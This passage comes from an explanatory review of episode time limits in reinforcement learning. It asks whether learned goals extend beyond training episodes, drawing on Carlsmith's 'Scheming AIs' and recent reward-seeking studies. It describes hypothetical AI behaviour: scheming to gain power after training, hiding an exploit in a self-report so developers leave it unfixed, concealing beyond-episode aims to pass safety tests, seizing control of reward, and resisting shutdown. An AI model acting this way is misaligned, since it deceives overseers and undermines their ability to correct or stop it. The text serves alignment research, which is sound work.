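Reminders alone thus account for little of the improvement. In another test, the models had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. This raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% with the countdown. GPT-4.1 improved less than it did with the countdown, and GPT-5-mini got slightly worse. At least for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the transcript seems to have contained enough information to estimate the time, but the model didn't use it until instructed to.

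Agents did not always fail because they lacked the exact time. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached more deals when it was told at every turn that the deadline was approaching, with no number, than when it was given the countdown. *AgentTime* (2026) similarly notes that agents keep failing even with access to timestamps. The countdown, however, made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations, partly because several almost never reached a deal with or without it.

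Sehgal and colleagues changed the input of models that had already finished training. Their experiment shows how those models respond to information about a deadline, but it cannot show what a model would learn if trained under a time limit.

### Timing an interval and knowing when the episode ends

An agent can time intervals accurately without having learned when its episode ends. In Deverett and colleagues' task, episodes ended after 300 seconds or 50 trials, but the agent had no reason to act differently in the last trial than in the first. It only needed a counter that restarted at each Ready cue.

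The clock in Pednekar and colleagues' agent would be of little use for timing the end of an episode. Its signal repeats every four frames, so it has the same value at frame 4 as at frame 20 and cannot indicate which mark is the last. The version of CogRNN that adapts to slower tasks has a related limitation, because its later layers do not use the position of the activity along the row, which distinguishes 500 steps since the start from 1000.

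The LSTM in the grid world tracked its position in the episode, but the time limit may not have been the cause. The reward fell with every step, so knowing the elapsed time was useful even without a limit. Successful episodes also ended early, and the average episode in the decoding test lasted 9.5 of the 32 steps allowed. And since the training code bootstrapped at timeouts, the learning targets included estimated reward beyond step 32. Reveron-Fonseca did not test a reward that did not depend on time.

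An agent can use a hidden deadline only if it keeps count from the start of the episode, learns at what count the episode ends, and can gain something by acting differently before then. In Hopper with a 300-step limit, an agent can gain extra distance by diving just before the end. One could train a recurrent agent on this task without a clock input. If it learned to dive, one could then reset its memory at step 200 and let the simulation run past the limit. If the agent times the dive by an internal count, it should dive near step 500 instead of step 300.

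## Do these results show that learned goals lack a time limit?

A Hopper agent without a clock assigns a posture the same value at step 10 as at step 990. One might conclude that systems trained without a clock also learn goals that have no time limit. Whether they do matters little for a hopping robot, but it could matter a great deal for a more capable system.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He put the probability at about 25%, assuming that standard methods had produced a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals and understands its own situation. Such a plan makes sense only for a model that cares about what happens after its training episode. If training on bounded episodes produced models that cared only about outcomes within those episodes,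 the models would have no reason to scheme in this way.

### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the stretch of time after a model's action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring the action's consequences. Later consequences don't affect the updates to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, and it can be much shorter.

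He contrasts it with the intuitive episode, which is the unit the designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or 1000 steps of Hopper. The two often coincide but can differ. In one of his examples, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. If the training method pushes the agent to give the reward away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

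A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes after the incentivized episode. Training can produce one without ever rewarding it. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want coins within that time, or to want as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence events trillions of years away.

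### Carlsmith's arguments on both sides

The simplest argument for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem could learn the goal of having the problem solved, and that goal need not end when the five minutes are up.

Even if a model learns a limit, it may be the wrong kind. Carlsmith defines episodes in calendar time, but a model may track simulated steps, tokens or mouse clicks. A budget of 100 clicks does little to limit calendar time if a user can wait a day before replying. A goal limited to that budget could therefore still extend beyond the episode.

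Designers may also want long-term goals. A company might train a model on short episodes but reward actions that its staff expect to raise profits over the next year. Similarly, safety training should teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade.

However, training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalizes that concern whenever it lowers the model's reward within the episode. If the mathematics model spent its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get a low score, and training would make that behaviour less likely. Designers can also deliberately offer a model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands how training works. After that, a model that wants coins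 over all time might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its goal.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could turn a short-term goal into a long-term one because a scheming model would score better. He doubts this would be easy, since training changes a model through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the strength of the connections in the man's brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the possibility, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable.

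The strongest argument against beyond-episode goals is that training penalizes them, but it applies only when they lead to different behaviour in training than within-episode goals do. In Hopper, training doesn't penalize them because the behaviour is always the same. Each reset erases everything the robot has done, so the agent never has a chance to give up reward in the current episode for reward in a later one.

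### From a missing clock to a timeless goal

The results on time-unaware agents suggest another argument for beyond-episode goals, separate from Carlsmith's:

1. Agents without a clock learn values that do not depend on the time.
2. Designers train many systems without a clock.
3. Those systems therefore have goals without a time limit, unless something adds one.

The first premise is true of an agent that stores one value for each observation and has no other way to tell the time. But a value that doesn't depend on the time can still reflect only a limited stretch of the future. At every step, a time-unaware Hopper agent with γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward 1000 steps away. The time limit also affects its values, as an apparent risk that the episode will end. In the undiscounted one-state task, one-step bootstrapping gives a value of 1000 if episodes last 1000 steps and 500 if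 they last 500.

A value estimate is also not a goal. In PPO, deleting the critic after training doesn't change how the agent acts, so value estimates without a time limit can be evidence about its goals only through their effect on the policy.

But the policy of a time-unaware agent reveals little about what training selected it for. Suppose a designer compares thousands of Hopper policies and keeps the one that travels farthest in 300 steps. If none of them receives the time or has a memory, the winner cannot save a dive for the end. It hops steadily at step 299 because it can't distinguish that step from earlier ones, not because the designer selected it for what happens at step 301.

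The Last Moment problem shows the same thing more clearly. If the agent has no clock and rewards aren't discounted, never jumping is the best policy both in a 1000-step episode and in a task that never ends. An observer who sees the agent stay in place for 1000 steps therefore can't tell whether it was trained on the total reward from 1000 steps or from an unlimited number.

The second premise fits the standard benchmarks, where agents see a clock only if one is added. It is less certain for systems with a memory, which may be able to work out the time themselves. The negotiation experiments suggest that language models often don't do this even when they could, so one can't assume either way whether a capable system knows the time.

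Finally, a goal can stay within the episode without referring to time. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer to a user is honest. Nothing that happens after it answers can make the answer more or less honest, so this goal gives it no reason to care about the future. An agent whose values and policy are entirely independent of the time therefore need not care about the indefinite future.

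Carlsmith's argument that goals have no time limit by default may still be right. It depends on how a goal-directed model would represent its goals, and experiments that leave out the clock input do not measure that.

### From a visible clock to a bounded goal

One could also argue the opposite, that a capable system which knows when its episodes end might learn to care only about what happens before then. Pardo and colleagues' time-aware Hopper dives just before the timeout, and their time-aware car overtakes only when time is short. So training does produce behaviour that depends on a deadline if the agent can see the time and earns more reward by using it.

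At least two goals would explain the Hopper agent's dive at the time limit. The agent's goal might be to travel as far as possible before the timeout. Or it might be to travel as far as possible over all time, with the agent having learned that its posture at the timeout doesn't affect anything afterwards. Because a reset always follows the timeout, diving is the best choice under either goal, so no record of behaviour up to step T can distinguish them.

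Extending the episode would not by itself show whether the learned goal has a time limit. The diving robot would fall, but so would an agent whose goal was distance over all time, if it had no warning of the extension. Researchers would have to tell the agent beforehand, in a form it could interpret, that the episode would continue, and then check whether it stayed upright. The clock is the only input to Hopper's policy network that could convey this.

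Resetting the clock has a similar limitation. If an experimenter reset it to its starting value at step 250, the agent would probably keep hopping, because its input would look like an early step. The ANYmal robot similarly kept walking when its clock stood still. Such results show that the policy acts on whatever deadline its input indicates, but not whether what happens after the deadline matters to the agent.

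A goal is also a doubtful explanation for the behavior of such a simple agent. The policy is a small network that converts twelve numbers into three torques, and we can describe everything it does without attributing a goal to it. Carlsmith judges even the much more capable AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, to be goal-directed only to some extent and still brittle in other ways. When he discusses scheming, he assumes much more than AlphaStar's level of goal-directedness, including the ability to reason about how to achieve a goal in unfamiliar circumstances.

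A better test would let the agent choose between reward in the current episode and more reward in a later one. Before turning to such experiments, it helps to know how far ahead an ordinary training method makes an agent look.

### How far ahead training makes an agent look

Partial-episode bootstrapping makes it less clear that an episode ends at its timeout. Neither Pardo and colleagues nor Carlsmith analyses this method in terms of the incentivized episode, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

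In the earlier Hopper example with invented speeds, diving with 20 steps left earns 80 before the timeout and steady hopping earns 60. But if the code bootstraps at the timeout with γ = 0.99, hopping is valued at 300 and diving at about 73, as in a task without a time limit. About 245 of the 300 points are for reward after the timeout, which the agent never receives. Training therefore pushes the agent to keep hopping, and it earns 20 points less in every episode than it would by diving. It reaches the timeout in a good posture for the next hop, but the reset puts it back at the start before it can make that hop.

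In this sense, training makes the agent take account of rewards past the end of the nominal episode, but not those in the next episode. Pardo and colleagues stress that their agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. They contrast this with White's earlier proposal, which treats a series of episodes as a single continuing task. The critic estimates value as if the Hopper continued from its current posture. If the agent could improve its starting position after the reset by exerting effort at step 299, partial-episode bootstrapping would give it no credit for doing so.

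Whether this lengthens the incentivized episode depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Carlsmith counts only consequences that actually occur and then influence the updates. He chooses not to count predicted consequences, as when a supervisor predicts how many coins an action will eventually bring and rewards the model immediately. On that reading, the incentivized episode cannot extend past the timeout, because nothing happens after it that could influence an update.

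The strict reading, which doesn't count predictions, is awkward for reinforcement learning, though. Each update in one-step Q-learning uses one real reward and a prediction of the rewards after it. On this reading, the incentivized episode would last only about one step, even for an agent that has learned to follow a long route to a goal. For partial-episode bootstrapping, it seems clearer to give two figures, one for real consequences, which stop at the timeout, and one for predicted consequences, which continue beyond it.

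Carlsmith warns that predictions could allow short episodes to produce models that optimize for the long term. The Hopper agent that trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for a million steps doesn't show this, because a policy can keep going that long without optimizing for rewards that far ahead. At γ = 0.99, almost all of the value in its training targets came from the next few hundred steps. The agent kept hopping because, at each point, staying upright led to more reward over those few hundred steps.

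The discount factor can also make the span shorter than the episode. Suppose a Hopper agent at step 100 of 1000 could give up a reward of 1 now to gain 100 at step 700, raising its total for the episode by 99. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth only 100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24, so training pushes the agent to refuse. The boundary isn't sharp, since a later reward of 1000 would be worth 2.4 and training would favour the trade. The table shows roughly how far ahead a reward has to be for its weight to fall to 5%.

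| Discount factor | Steps ahead at which a reward's weight falls to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 3000 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 |

With bootstrapping at timeouts, these distances are the same at every step, whatever the time limit. The agent then looks ahead to something like a receding horizon, which may be much shorter or much longer than a 1000-step episode. Without such bootstrapping, the timeout cuts short any distance that would extend past it. A designer who knows only the time limit therefore doesn't know how far ahead training encourages the agent to look.

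### Incentives that cross episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training can make an agent sacrifice present reward for later reward that its designer meant it to ignore. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
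|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the present step, but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent does not observe its previous action. The experimenters set γ to 0, which was meant to make the agent maximize only the present step's reward and therefore defect. In Carlsmith's terms, each step is an intuitive episode, and cooperation is a sign that the incentivized episode is longer.

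Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, defected as intended and almost never learned to cooperate. Carlsmith cites this as evidence that training can limit an agent's incentives to a short episode even when its actions affect later episodes.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The individual learners still had γ = 0, but they often learned to cooperate when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short. Each learner plays its own copy of the game. A learner that usually cooperates tends to be in the better state, so it scores about 0 when the algorithm compares learners, while one that usually defects scores about −0.5. The copying step can therefore spread cooperation even though each learner's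 own updates favour defection.

Q-learning sometimes produced cooperation without any such outer process. In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The same behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3000.

The cause is a form of state aliasing. The agent can't see its previous action, so it keeps one average reward for cooperating and one for defecting. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that takes a random action only 10% of the time mostly repeats its previous action. Its cooperative moves usually follow cooperation and earn 0. When it defects repeatedly, every defection after the first earns −0.5. The two averages can end up almost equal, at around −0.07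 in the cooperating runs, and the agent keeps returning to cooperation. As in the Two-Goal Gridworld, missing information makes the agent's estimates depend on its own behavior.

In the Q-learning experiment, however, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting and receiving −0.5, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of initialization, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with γ = 0 can develop a habit that benefits its future self, but the figure of 10 in 30 does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary training.

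Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. The learners move between copies of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a cooperative move goes to a different learner. This prevented majority cooperation in every Q-learning run and reduced cooperation to near the baseline level in population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacements after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

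Swapping environments did not work as a remedy in a less artificial simulation, in which a program recommended news articles and its choices changed what readers liked and who kept visiting. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the program's predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the groups of readers became less alike, so the best recommendations differed between copies of the program.

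Incentives can cross episodes, then, only if an action in one episode affects later ones and something in the training process favours the agents that benefit. Hopper's reset rules out the first condition. Language model training could meet both, for example if several copies of a model work on the same code. Carlsmith adds that selection by an outer process may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights. He also notes that if each predicted token is treated as an episode, language models do face a cross-episode incentive, because training encourages some computation that helps with later tokens.

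### Models that seek reward within the episode

Recent work on language models treats reward itself as a possible goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow what they believe the grader prefers, their behaviour will differ widely.

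The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. As a check, the study applied the method to an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding feature, that model's gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

These results make it more plausible that a model could learn to pursue reward, but they don't show over what period it would do so. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group together models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim. *Scheming AIs* treats this difference as crucial, since a model that seeks approval to protect another aim may be scheming. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study, likewise suggests that the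 strongest reason to expect difficulty correcting models is that they might please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) examines models that want reward only on the current episode. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one transcript can contain several episodes. If a model finishes a task and is then rewarded separately for reporting honestly how it did it, the report is a new episode. A model that cares only about the current episode would have no reason to protect its earlier self in the report.

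*Fitness-Seekers* also describes a narrower possibility, in which a model chooses each action only for that action's own return. Discounting can make this return differ from the total reward for the episode. In the calculation above, for example, discounting made an agent refuse a trade that would have raised its total by 99. If a model receives one reward at the end and there is no discounting, aiming for each action's return leads to the same behaviour as aiming for the whole episode's reward.

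A model whose goal covers only its current episode must still estimate how long that episode is. Redwood Research points out that if such a model treated its entire deployment as one long episode, it could have the time and a reason to seize control of its reward.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post from 2026, asks how likely a reward-seeking model is to want reward beyond the episode. A model might want this because the text that language models first train on often refers to a model as a single individual, which could lead it to identify with every copy that shares its weights and want reward for all of them. Wanting reward within the episode is also so similar to wanting it beyond the episode that a model could easily drift from one to the other.

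The main argument against learned goals extending beyond the episode is that such goals can lower the score on the present one. For example, a model whose goal was reward across episodes might hide an exploit when asked to report on its own conduct, so that developers would not fix it, and lose reward for the dishonest report. This pressure exists only if episodes interact, and the post says that current training on tasks with automatically checkable answers seems to lack it. Hopper is similar in that nothing the agent does can reveal whether its goal extends to later episodes.

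A model could respond to the pressure by giving up its wider aim or by hiding it until training is over. The post tentatively divides near-future reward-seekers as follows:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only on the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and hides this to preserve its aim | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and does not hide it | 20% |

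These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply only to models that seek reward. They rely partly on the expectation that training episodes will interact more in future and that near-future models won't be very good at protecting their aims. The post also warns that developers may unintentionally favour models that hide, because those models are more likely to pass safety tests. The probabilities could therefore be less reassuring for a deployed model than for one fresh from training.

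### The case for fixed-horizon objectives

If a model does not learn a suitable time limit for its goal, designers could try to build one in. This is attractive because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off or changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the argument: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent whose objective ended at a fixed time would have no such reason after that time, because it would have nothing left to achieve.

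In the one-state task, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that is switched off loses whatever return it still expects. Without a time limit, that loss is always 100, however long the agent has been running. With a deadline, it is 63.4 when 100 steps are left, 1 when one step is left and 0 afterwards. With a receding horizon, where the agent always looks 100 steps ahead, the loss stays at about 63.4, so its incentive to resist shutdown never shrinks. This is an extrapolation from a toy problem, but it suggests that the safety benefit depends on having a real deadline and not just a short look-ahead.

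An agent with a deadline still has a reason to resist being switched off before the deadline, and a long deadline may give it plenty of time to do harm. A deadline also removes any reason for the agent to avoid damage that appears afterward. Hopper's dive is a mild example. Carlsmith gives a more serious one, in which a system completes a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. He suggests that people could guard against such outcomes by judging the long-term effects of a model's proposals themselves.

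This would also allow short-horizon models to help with long-term projects. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. A model proposes one step at a time, choosing each step only for the reward that proposal will earn. If the person can recognize good proposals but not invent them, the model earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead towards the billion. He thinks much AI safety research could work the same way, through short experiments, code reviews and papers that people can check.

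He lists several reasons why this may not be enough. Some important tasks may be too difficult for people to check. Designers may not have enough control over a model's learned goals to make them short-term, and the experiments with time-aware agents do not solve this problem. Someone could also turn a powerful short-horizon model into a long-horizon one fairly easily. And systems trained directly for long-term results might work better, which would give companies that want to maximize next year's profits a strong incentive to build them.
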